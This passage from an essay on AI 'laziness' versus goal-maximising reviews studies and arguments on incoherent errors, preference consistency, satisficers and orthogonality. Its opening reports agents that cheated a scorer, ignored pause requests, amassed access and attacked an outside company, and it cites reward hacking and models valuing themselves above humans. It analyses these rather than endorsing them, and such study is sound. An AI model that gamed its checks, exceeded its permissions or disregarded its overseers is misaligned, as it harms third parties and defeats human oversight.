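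Each of these agents had a single task, and the best result it could achieve was a pass. The agents behaved less like maximisers than like satisficers that wrongly believed they had not yet reached their threshold. If they had any aversion to effort, it was too weak to stop them.

The attack ended for reasons other than the agents tiring of it. On 12 July a large share of their runs ended at the same time, and METR could not establish why. The agents still running were also finding little that would help them with the scorer.

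The agents were more persistent than consistent. They divided up the work, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But they duplicated each other's efforts, ignored requests to pause and sometimes got in each other's way. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. Others risked failing their tasks to run experiments that might help the rest, although many of these agents believed they could no longer pass.

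One agent recognised that its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, and waited. When another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first went ahead. Other agents read the messages, decided the attack was unethical and refused to join. A maximiser with a fixed goal would not take on another agent's goal so easily, unless doing so served its own.

The agents gathered access and information, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they may not have worked out for themselves that this would be useful. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training reinforced the cheating, so the agents may have been repeating methods that had earned rewards before.

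The agents that took part were a small minority of those OpenAI started, and they usually had an impossible task, so we cannot infer from their behaviour how a typical agent responds to difficulty. Once the attack was under way, though, most agents in contact with the group joined in. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

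METR's investigators, one of whom came from Redwood Research, had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 very long records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the scale of the activity.

OpenAI later tested how readily a model would break into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. How relentlessly a model pursues a goal may therefore depend heavily on the setting it runs in.

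### Systematic and scattered errors

An AI system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. If it is muddled, its failures should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, used this idea to examine how models fail. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its average error into two parts:

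Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a user repeatedly asks three systems for ten paperclips, and each system makes one of two numbers, equally often.

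| System | Paperclips made | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overproducer | 13 or 15 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Erratic | 6 or 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Nearly exact | 9 or 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The overproducer always makes too many, as if it had the wrong target. The erratic system is off by about as much overall, but in no consistent direction. The nearly exact system is far more accurate than either, yet its incoherence is also 100%, because incoherence depends on the make-up of the error, not its size.

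Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. For the software repairs, they compared which checks each attempt passed.

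On all of these tasks, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took them more reasoning or more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions tend to need more reasoning. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate overall, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

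The results for larger models were less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to that point, but their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that a model learns what to aim for before it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

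Averaging can remove much of the inconsistency. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers cut it to a tenth. But an agent acting in the world can't always average over several attempts, because it may not be able to undo the first one and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for systems that developers have trained towards the wrong goal, since more capable models would learn that goal more accurately. They therefore think researchers should give relatively more attention to reward hacking and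 badly chosen training goals.

### Does the Hot Mess study measure the right thing?

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with what makes an AI dangerous. Like the nearly exact system in the table, a superhuman system that hardly ever failed could still count as highly incoherent if its few small errors were random. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything, would count as perfectly coherent.

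One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and that they would revise their work. The researcher suggested consistency of errors across samples as a more precise name. The revised version uses "error-incoherence" and describes its relationship with model size as dependent on the experiment.

RobertM also argues that some of the bias in the study reflects a lack of ability. The smallest models that imitated the step-by-step program missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they had a different goal. If so, the lower bias in larger models shows that they are more able, but is only weak evidence about how their goals develop.

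Another problem is that the measure compares separate attempts. Suppose an AI adopts a random goal each time someone starts it, collecting stamps in one run and coins in the next, and then pursues that goal relentlessly until someone switches it off. Its failures would differ between runs, but in each run it could be as dangerous as a maximiser. The researcher acknowledged in reply that the study had not examined whether a model's errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other.

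One commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that an AI that is very good at achieving goals but has the wrong one will usually know which action serves that goal best, and so should make the same choice each time. Scattered failures would then be evidence against this kind of AI, though the commenter called it extremely weak. An exception, raised in another comment, is that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors, for example, has to vary its moves, or its opponent will learn to predict them.

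Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question does not prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence. A question may have one wrong answer that looks right at a glance and three others that look plausible only after a long argument. Short attempts would then tend to produce the same mistake, while long attempts would produce different ones. The question itself would create this pattern, whoever was answering. A model might also reason for longer because it is already unsure, in which case uncertainty would cause both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers.

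Together, these objections weaken the study's conclusions about future AI, but not the correlation with longer reasoning. The study gives little reason to expect greater intelligence to make a system either more or less consistent in its goals.

### Consistent preferences

Researchers can also test for consistency by asking a model which outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models have circular preferences, the kind that a money pump exploits, and found very few in the largest models.

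The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model's choice can depend on which option comes first.

Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues estimated two numbers for each outcome: its average utility, μ, and how much that utility varies, σ². They assumed that this variation follows a bell curve. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

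P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 2, property rights for AIs have an average utility of 1, and each has a variance of ½. The fraction equals 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If a single set of such numbers predicts most of the model's choices, its preferences fit a utility function.

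Larger models had more definite preferences and fitted this description better. The researchers also checked whether the models' preferences among sets of three outcomes formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems as they get larger, and report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. If the researchers are right, larger models come closer to meeting two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions, completeness and transitivity.

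A test that accepts only "A" or "B" as an answer can't record that a model has no preference or can't compare the two outcomes, so the test might make the model's preferences look more complete than they are.

A system can also easily avoid circular preferences without caring about the outcomes it ranks. A program that always chose the outcome with the longer description would do this, as long as no two descriptions were the same length. A language model might likewise rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people usually rank them. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models are not merely repeating opinions, but consistency alone doesn't show whether they are right.

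Most importantly, the researchers mainly studied models' stated preferences, and an agent whose stated preferences are consistent may not act on them. Someone can say every day that they would rather be fit than watch television, and still watch television every evening. To show that a model resembles a maximiser, researchers would also have to show that it works towards the outcomes it ranks highly, particularly when that takes many steps.

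*Utility Engineering* and the Hot Mess study do not really contradict each other, because larger models can be very consistent when choosing between two short descriptions and still make scattered errors when solving a difficult problem.

### Goals with a limit

Developers might hope to avoid maximisers by giving AI systems goals that can be satisfied. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would stick to such goals in four simple simulations inspired by biology and economics. It ran two small, now old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every simulation, with 100 steps per run.

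In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as an animal keeps its body temperature steady. At each step it chose how much to add, and the quantity also changed at random, falling by one unit on average. A sensible strategy was therefore to add about one unit per step, and nothing when the quantity was high. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but at every step when the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of the difference. In a second simulation, it had to control two such quantities at once.

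Another simulation involved a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish, capped at 20 units. From a full stock, the model could take five units at every step indefinitely. If it took everything, only one unit would grow back for the next step. In the last simulation, the model could divide up to ten units per step between two totals. Each extra unit was worth less as a total grew, and the model lost points when the totals diverged, so the best policy was to keep them balanced.

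The models often did well at first, sometimes for tens of steps, and in some runs they did so to the end. In others they began adding more and more to a quantity that was already too high, or concentrated on one objective and neglected the other. Some fell into repetitive patterns that the task didn't call for. The models could always see the rules, the full history of results and the points they were losing. They had nothing to gain by exploiting the scoring system, because the desired behaviour also earned the most points.

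Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble runaway optimisation, in which a system pushes one measure as far as it can. But they also found that the models tended to copy their own earlier actions, and suggest that this might explain the apparent maximising. For example, a model that has added 2, 3 and then 4 units may add 5 because that continues the series.

Offering the system an easier way to increase the quantity could help distinguish these explanations. A system that wanted more would take it, while one that was continuing a pattern might ignore it and keep writing larger numbers. The experiment did not include this test. The researchers also identified many of the failures by manually reading the records, which makes it harder to say how common each kind was.

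Whatever the cause, the models did not stop once there was enough, which is the behaviour that would make a satisficer safe. Effort aversion would not have helped, because writing "50" takes a model no more work than writing "5". A language model in charge of a real supply of fish or medicine could do damage by continuing a pattern, without wanting anything, just as a thermostat with a faulty switch can overheat a house.

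### Tireless but inconsistent

None of these studies found anything close to a strict maximiser. This supports critics of the maximiser model, but it does not mean that current systems are lazy. In the Hot Mess study, the models' errors were most scattered when the models reasoned longest. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked for days while changing their aims, obstructing each other and misunderstanding how to pass.

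An inconsistent system can do a lot of work and achieve little, whereas a lazy one would do little work in the first place. A lazy group of agents given an impossible task would have sent a few messages and stopped. The inconsistent group sent 70,000 messages and files without improving its scores, and still broke into another company. It could cause harm without a stable goal because enough agents worked towards roughly the same end for a few days.

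A more ambitious project, such as taking control away from humanity, would probably require much more consistency. Thousands of agents might have to follow one plan for months or years, and this group had trouble coordinating even for less than a week. For now, inconsistency may be an obstacle to that kind of catastrophe.

Developers want to remove this obstacle. A system that forgets what it is doing halfway through a long job is of little use, and several commenters on the Hot Mess study pointed out that companies are working hard to build systems that can follow complex goals for longer. Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing training to keep its models on their original tasks when they discover new tools or meet persuasive agents, which should make the models more consistent. It is also training them to stop when a task is impossible, which should make them less persistent in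 those cases.

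## Would laziness persist as AI becomes more intelligent?

If developers ended up with a lazy AI, they would probably go on to build a more intelligent one, which might not be lazy. That would depend partly on how intelligence relates to motivation, and partly on which systems developers train and customers buy.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls intelligence and goals "orthogonal", or at right angles, because he pictures them as the axes of a graph with a possible agent at nearly every point.

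Bostrom accepts that some combinations of intelligence and goals might be impossible or might not last. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or enough processing power for the goal to guide its decisions. An intelligent agent that could modify itself and had "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom called these constraints weak in 2012, but *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that he dropped the word from a later version.

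In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if read literally. He defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to work with and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong says that anyone who denies this version would have to believe there is a goal that no efficient agent could have, even if a whole society badly wanted to build such an agent and had a million years to try.

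Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be unusually complicated or inefficient, because the only difficulty it faces is the difficulty of the goal itself. In the article's example, aliens pay a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that simply wanted them need not have any either. If the aliens wanted the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even, nobody could earn the money, and no agent could achieve that goal, however intelligent.

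Suppose the aliens instead offered a fortune to anyone who made ten paperclips and then spent the rest of the year in bed. Most people could do that, and being more intelligent would not make it harder. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could want ten paperclips and a long rest, or it could want to keep making paperclips forever. The thesis therefore counts against both the claim that intelligence must make agents lazy and the claim that it must stop them from being lazy.

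Bostrom comes close to discussing laziness when he says it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien that had evolved cared about how much energy it spent, as well as about food, injury and predators. He says an artificial mind need not care about any of these things, which leaves open the possibility that it might. Tarsney is similarly cautious, reading the thesis as saying that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, whether that is human welfare or "an intrinsic aversion to power". On this reading, high intelligence neither guarantees nor rules out an aversion to effort.

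### Which kinds of laziness are goals?

The thesis is about what agents want, so it doesn't apply to laziness that comes from limited computation. The machine that misread addresses because it had only a second for each letter became more careful on a faster processor, although its goal stayed the same. A more intelligent program might do as well on the old processor by reading addresses in a cleverer way. This kind of laziness fades as intelligence grows, almost by definition, though harder tasks could bring it back.

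If an agent wants only ten paperclips, becoming more intelligent does not in itself give it a reason to want more. But an agent might instead stop at ten because finding a way to make more seemed too much trouble. A more intelligent agent may find that search easy, and so may not stop at ten.

Effort aversion is harder to classify. The orthogonality thesis covers an agent that dislikes using electricity, because that is a goal about the world, but an agent that dislikes thinking has a goal about its own mind. Armstrong excludes goals such as wanting to be much less efficient, because he doubts that an agent with such a goal would ever have become intelligent. Arbital also sets aside goals that specify how an agent must think rather than what it must achieve. But Armstrong's doubt applies best to an agent that has to improve itself. Developers can train a model that would not have made the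 effort itself, and people can be fairly intelligent while disliking hard thought.

An agent may stop looking lazy as it becomes more intelligent, even if it remains averse to effort. The effort-averse agent stopped after five paperclips because the sixth wasn't worth the effort. If a more intelligent version finds a method that takes half the effort per paperclip, it will make ten. If the method takes a hundredth of the effort, it will make 500. It would then look hard-working, although it dislikes effort exactly as much as before.

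Taking shortcuts is a way to reach a goal rather than a goal in itself. A more intelligent agent will notice shortcuts that a less intelligent one missed, but it will also be better at doing the job properly and may need them less often. Whether it takes shortcuts or does the job properly will depend largely on what people reward.

### From possible to likely

Critics of the orthogonality thesis often complain that people argue for it as a claim about what is possible and then use it as if it showed what is likely. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns only which combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, and Arbital adds that it has no bearing on what researchers would want to build. One of Arbital's arguments for the thesis is that if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible minds, and it would be surprising if none had some given property.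 This is a reason to think strange minds are possible, but not that anybody will build one.

People who hope for lazy AI could make the same mistake. A superintelligence could be content with ten paperclips, but that is no reason to expect it to be. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but "make ten paperclips" is about as simple as "make as many as possible".

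*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist but denies that competition would produce one. As an AI learns more, its understanding of the world changes, and paperclips may have no obvious place in it. An AI devoted to them would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and paperclips, and resist changes that might make it more competitive. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have this burden and might eventually displace it. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, similarly argues that an AI without the overhead of making useless paperclips would become better at surviving than one with it.

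If these two arguments are right, a lazy AI would probably do even worse than a paperclip maximiser, though neither argument is about laziness. Its rivals would be improving themselves while it was idle, and an agent content with ten paperclips has little use for more intelligence once it has made them.

Arbital argues that a paperclip maximiser can do scientific research now because it knows as well as anyone that knowledge will help it make more paperclips later. The April post accepts this but doubts that such an agent's motives would survive repeated competition. Whether they would depends largely on how burdensome the translation is, which the post doesn't estimate. For a superintelligence, keeping track of what counts as a paperclip might take a trivial share of its computation.

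One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being sophisticated. The reply was that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Ants are an even better example of laziness persisting, since about half the workers in a typical colony are idle at any one time despite millions of years of competition.

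The post gives more weight to the possibility that one AI could win early and shut out all competition, so that even a poor goal would survive. It answers that keeping control would itself require a great deal of intelligence. It also lists results that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training goals even as their understanding of the world changes. For now, though, people decide which systems survive, and a paperclip company has no use for an AI that stops making paperclips to concentrate on being intelligent.

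In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor thinks that intelligence affects an agent's values without leading all agents to the same goal. One of her arguments is that money pumps push intelligent agents towards the kind of preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern described, so very different preferences would fit awkwardly with high intelligence. This is a problem for a satisficer that follows a crude rule of thumb, but not for one with a limited goal. An agent that gives a utility of 1 to any outcome with at least ten paperclips and 0 to every other outcome can meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions.

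Taylor also argues that people who have thought more about a question of value are more likely to accept certain counterintuitive answers. One is that people are far too cautious when they bet, because they implausibly treat further gains as worth much less than the first ones. If reflection leads agents to value a second million dollars nearly as much as the first, more intelligent agents might be harder to satisfy. But Taylor gives no figures, and people who enjoy thinking about such questions may have unusual values to begin with.

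*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between building an AI with any goal you like and building one that can switch goals while it is running. The second kind needs a planner, separate from its goal, that can work out what to do for whichever goal it currently has. Planning at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train systems to respond more directly, in ways that suit the rewards used in training. Those responses may be very bad under a different reward.

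The post is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which concerns only which agents are possible. But it suggests that in a trained system, laziness or persistence may be a set of habits tangled up with its skills, rather than a preference it weighs each time. Such habits could carry over to tasks where nobody wanted them.

Heylighen rejects the thesis more firmly. He argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so its intelligence comes with values built in. Even if he is right about organisms, an AI learns what its training rewards, so any values that came with its intelligence would reflect that training. The question is then whether developers and customers favour lazy systems, and people disagree about that.

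### The mouse in the maze

titotal, who expects AI to become lazy without anyone intending it, compares training to breeding mice. A researcher who wants the best maze-solver puts a mouse at one end of a maze and some cheese at the other, and times how long it takes for the cheese to disappear. The researcher can't see into the maze and doesn't know that its walls have weak points, which a mouse can squeeze through.

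An honest mouse takes the long way round and learns how to find its way through mazes, while a cheating mouse goes through a weak point in the wall and reaches the cheese in seconds. Judging only by the times, the researcher keeps the cheats and gets rid of the honest mice, the only ones that could solve a maze. If the researcher finds a weak point and blocks it, the mice use another, and they have to learn the whole maze only when no useful gap is left.

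titotal adds that every AI system is under pressure to use few resources. Companies pay heavily for data, computers and electricity, and customers don't want to pay too much or wait too long. Suppose two models seem equally impressive at coding, but one takes twice as much money to train and twice as long to respond. The company will probably drop it, even if it was writing careful code while the other copied code and flattered the user.

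titotal expects shortcuts to be harder to get away with in mathematics, where computers can often check an answer, than in political science, where people disagree about the right answer and may wait years for evidence.

This explains well why AI systems take shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they would want less. A mouse that cheats wants the cheese as much as one that doesn't. A mouse too averse to effort to move would never have reached the cheese, and the researcher would have got rid of it first. Blocking the obvious gaps also makes cheating harder, so the mice that still cheat will be those that search most persistently for other gaps, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a scorer.

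titotal also has an argument about ambition. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that training will tend to produce broad goals. An AI can learn to cut down trees in general in many different settings, but it can learn to cut down one particular tree only where that tree stands. titotal replies that a desire to cut down every tree will last only until the AI fells one in George's back garden and George sues the company. The AI could keep the desire and hide it, but that would take cunning and resources, so an AI that simply learned to leave George's trees alone would outcompete it. Similarly, an AI that spent its time planning to become the best Go player in ten thousand years would lose to one that concentrated on the current game.

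In both examples, training discourages an ambition that interferes with the task. It would have less effect on an ambition that didn't interfere. A Go player can hope to be world champion without thinking about it during a game, so the hope need not take up any playing time. Similarly, an AI wouldn't need much cunning to leave a tree alone while the tree's owner is watching, and the more intelligent the AI is, the smaller the share of its resources this would take.

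### What customers pay for

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite from the same industry. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they argue that companies probably won't make lazy AI because that isn't the best way to make a profit. Users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests, and companies don't want it to be lazy about thinking clearly or keeping users engaged and attached.

Customers may discourage obvious laziness while rewarding shortcuts they can't see. After users complained that GPT-4 left programs unfinished, OpenAI soon released a version meant to fix the problem. But these users could see that code was missing. They would have been slower to notice an invented test result, which is closer to the kind of laziness titotal expects.

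A customer who pays by the token wants an AI to do no more thinking than the job needs, and a company that charges a fixed monthly fee has a reason to keep answers short because it pays for the long ones. But the amount of thinking worth buying depends on its price and the value of the job. Suppose an extra million tokens would raise an agent's chance of completing a $100 job by five percentage points. That is worth $5, so the customer should buy the tokens if they cost $2 but not if they cost $10. If the price falls from $10 to $2, a customer who is just as careful with money will want a more persistent agent.

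Some developers let customers adjust how much effort a model puts in, as with the reasoning setting in Gemini 3 Flash, so effort is not a fixed trait of the model. Someone might turn it down for a birthday message and up for a tax return. High settings deserve the most safety attention, since OpenAI found that the agents using the most reasoning effort were the main drivers of the Hugging Face attack.

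### Penalties for long answers

Developers can also train models to save effort. The most straightforward method that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes is to reduce the reward for a correct answer according to its length:

Reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

where the length is in tokens and γ is a small number that determines the size of the penalty. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem if it writes 1,000 tokens and a 90% chance if it writes 4,000.

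| Penalty per token (γ) | Average reward for 1,000 tokens | Average reward for 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 0.0002 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

The smaller penalty favours the longer, more reliable attempt, and the larger penalty favours the shorter one. Under the larger penalty, a correct answer that takes 5,000 tokens earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer, so the model has no incentive to solve problems that need at least that many tokens.

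Training of this kind can therefore produce something that looks like laziness. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often makes models perform worse, and *PACE* (2026) describes "length collapse", in which a model's answers lose quality as they get shorter.

Researchers treat this as a fault and are trying to correct it. *SmartThinker* (2026) estimates the best reasoning length for each question and adjusts the length penalty to avoid wrongly penalising correct answers. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning into steps, estimates how much each contributes, and directs the penalty at those that contribute little. Both methods reward a model for reaching correct answers with less reasoning, not for getting fewer answers right.

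Shorter reasoning can even improve a model's answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy usually rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then declines. It also reports that models tend to reason for too long about simple problems and too little about complex ones. If developers corrected both tendencies, a model might look lazier on simple problems and more hard-working on complex ones, even though its goals had not changed.

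### Training on long tasks

Developers are also training agents to work for longer. *KLong* (2026) deals with tasks that can take more than 12 hours, which makes it impractical to train an agent on repeated attempts at the whole task. The researchers instead raise the time limit in stages, so the agent learns from longer and longer attempts.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) shows that this kind of training can go too far. It compares agents trained on example runs of different lengths, labelled 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The 4K agent was not persistent enough, and the 12K agent was about right. The 16K agent was the most persistent in recovering from setbacks, but it kept going when it should have stopped.

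On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took an average of 13 rounds of work. The 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and took an average of 23 rounds. Eight attempts each are too few to show that the longer training lowered the success rate, but the records of another task, writing a program to collect data from web pages, suggest how it could. The 16K agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either kept trying to fix it or broke the program in the process. In other runs, it checked its work only roughly and finished with errors remaining.

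The agent had apparently learned a general habit of continuing, whether or not it helped. This fits the suggestion in *Orthogonality is expensive* that trained systems rely on learned responses instead of working everything out from scratch. An agent that learned to stop early could do so just as indiscriminately, and then making it more intelligent might not be enough to change the habit.

Longer runs aren't always a sign of persistence, though. In one round of training in *T1* (2026), a technical mistake caused 98.3% of the agents' attempts to write full summaries of their work to fail. The agents forgot what they had already done and repeated it, so the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Penalising length would not have fixed the failed summaries that caused the repetition.

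### Economy and modesty

Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies will produce lazy systems comes from confusing economical agents, which use few resources to get a given result, with modest agents, which settle for a small result.

Suppose an AI has a million tokens to spend and needs 1,000 to get each paperclip made. If its developers train it to use only 500, and it wants as many paperclips as it can get, it will make 2,000 instead of 1,000. If it wants only ten, it will still stop at ten and save 5,000 tokens. Training a maximiser to use fewer tokens therefore doesn't make it aim for less, and may enable it to do more. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists efficiency, along with survival and resources, among the things that competition would lead agents to pursue.

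titotal is probably right that companies will favour economical systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that they won't want systems that give up. The same agent can suit both demands by thinking briefly at each step and working all night. How modest it is may depend more on what people ask it to do. Someone who asks for a flight to Madrid wants one flight, and a developer who trains an agent on many such errands rewards it for finishing them. That may teach it to stop when the job is done, although some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept working for days after they had everything they needed to pass.

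Other goals have no natural end. Companies generally want more profit and want users to spend more time with their products. titotal quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that people will want AI to do things that require long-term planning, such as running factories and winning elections. titotal accepts that AI might have fairly broad goals but doesn't expect them to extend to conquering the world, just as an office worker who schemes to protect their job doesn't want to rule a country. That may be true of most jobs, but if a company tells an AI to increase the company's profits without saying how much is enough, a penalty for long answers won't limit how much profit the AI pursues.

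## Would a lazy AI make itself, or build, something that is not lazy?

Developers and customers could put an end to an AI's laziness, and so could the AI itself if it can rewrite its own code or build other AI systems. Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser because that would be the easiest way to reach its threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that hates work would get something more hard-working to do it.

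### Armstrong's argument

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong considers a satisficer whose threshold applies to expected utility. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its threshold is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is at least 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't make more or keep counting the ones it has.

Until then, it needs a plan. Armstrong points out that it could avoid working one out by turning into a maximiser with the same utility function, U, because in general

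E(U if there is a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U if there is a satisficer of U)

A satisficer sometimes takes a worse action than a maximiser would, so if some complicated plan would get the satisficer to its threshold, a maximiser in its place would find that plan or a better one. The satisficer therefore only has to rewrite itself as a maximiser, which may be simple for an AI that already knows how to modify itself. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to forbid every variant of this self-modification.

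He mentions one exception to the inequality, that other agents might punish an agent for being a maximiser. Limited computation creates another, because a strict maximiser would still be comparing plans long after the satisficer had finished. A real AI could only turn itself into something that searches harder, which would often but not always do better.

### Sally and the game show

Several commenters on Armstrong's post doubted that a satisficer would need to rewrite itself. One asked why it wouldn't just act like a maximiser if that were the best way to reach its threshold. A commenter called BruceyB answered with an example.

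Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, and she has been invited onto a game show. It starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

A maximiser would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so if Sally became one, she would expect

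½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second figure meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game begins.

Like a dieter who throws away the biscuits, Sally can't trust her later self. But she doesn't need to become a maximiser to solve this problem. If she could bind herself to refuse the 9, she would also expect 9 paperclips, and she could remain a satisficer in everything else. Commenters added that a satisficer would not need to rewrite itself if it chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. But it could still choose any strategy that reached its threshold.

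The example also works only if Sally's target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If it were 8.5, she would be content as she is. If it were 9.5, she would refuse the 9 anyway, so rewriting herself would gain her nothing.

More generally, a satisficer has no reason to change itself if it expects to reach its threshold as it is. Armstrong replied that a satisficer content to stay as it was forever would never get anything done. That doesn't seem to hold for easy tasks, since an AI that can make ten paperclips in a minute can simply make them. His argument is stronger for hard tasks. An AI that has to cure a disease may fall short of its threshold for years, and during that time it could try rewriting itself.

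### Where to put the ceiling

Another commenter pointed out two ways to write a formula for an agent that wants only nine paperclips. One caps expected utility, min(E[U], 9), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The other caps the utility of each outcome before taking the expectation, E[min(U, 9)]. Given a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none, the first formula gives the maximum score of 9, while the second gives almost zero.

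| Formula | Nine paperclips for certain | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling: E[U] | 9 | 10 |
| Ceiling on expected utility: min(E[U], 9) | 9 | 9 |
| Ceiling on each outcome: E[min(U, 9)] | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An agent with a ceiling on expected utility would accept the gamble as readily as the nine paperclips, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. An agent with a ceiling on each outcome would reject the gamble, so it has a good reason not to become a maximiser of U, which would choose it. Sally would also have no reason to rewrite herself if she had a ceiling on each outcome. A tenth paperclip would be worth nothing to her, so she would expect 8.5 whatever she did.

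But an agent that always chooses the action with the highest E[min(U, 9)] is already a maximiser, like the one that keeps checking its paperclips in case it has miscounted. When a commenter pressed Armstrong on this, he replied that they were arguing about words. Satisficers in his sense, which is closer to Simon's, tend to become maximisers, while those in the other sense are maximisers already.

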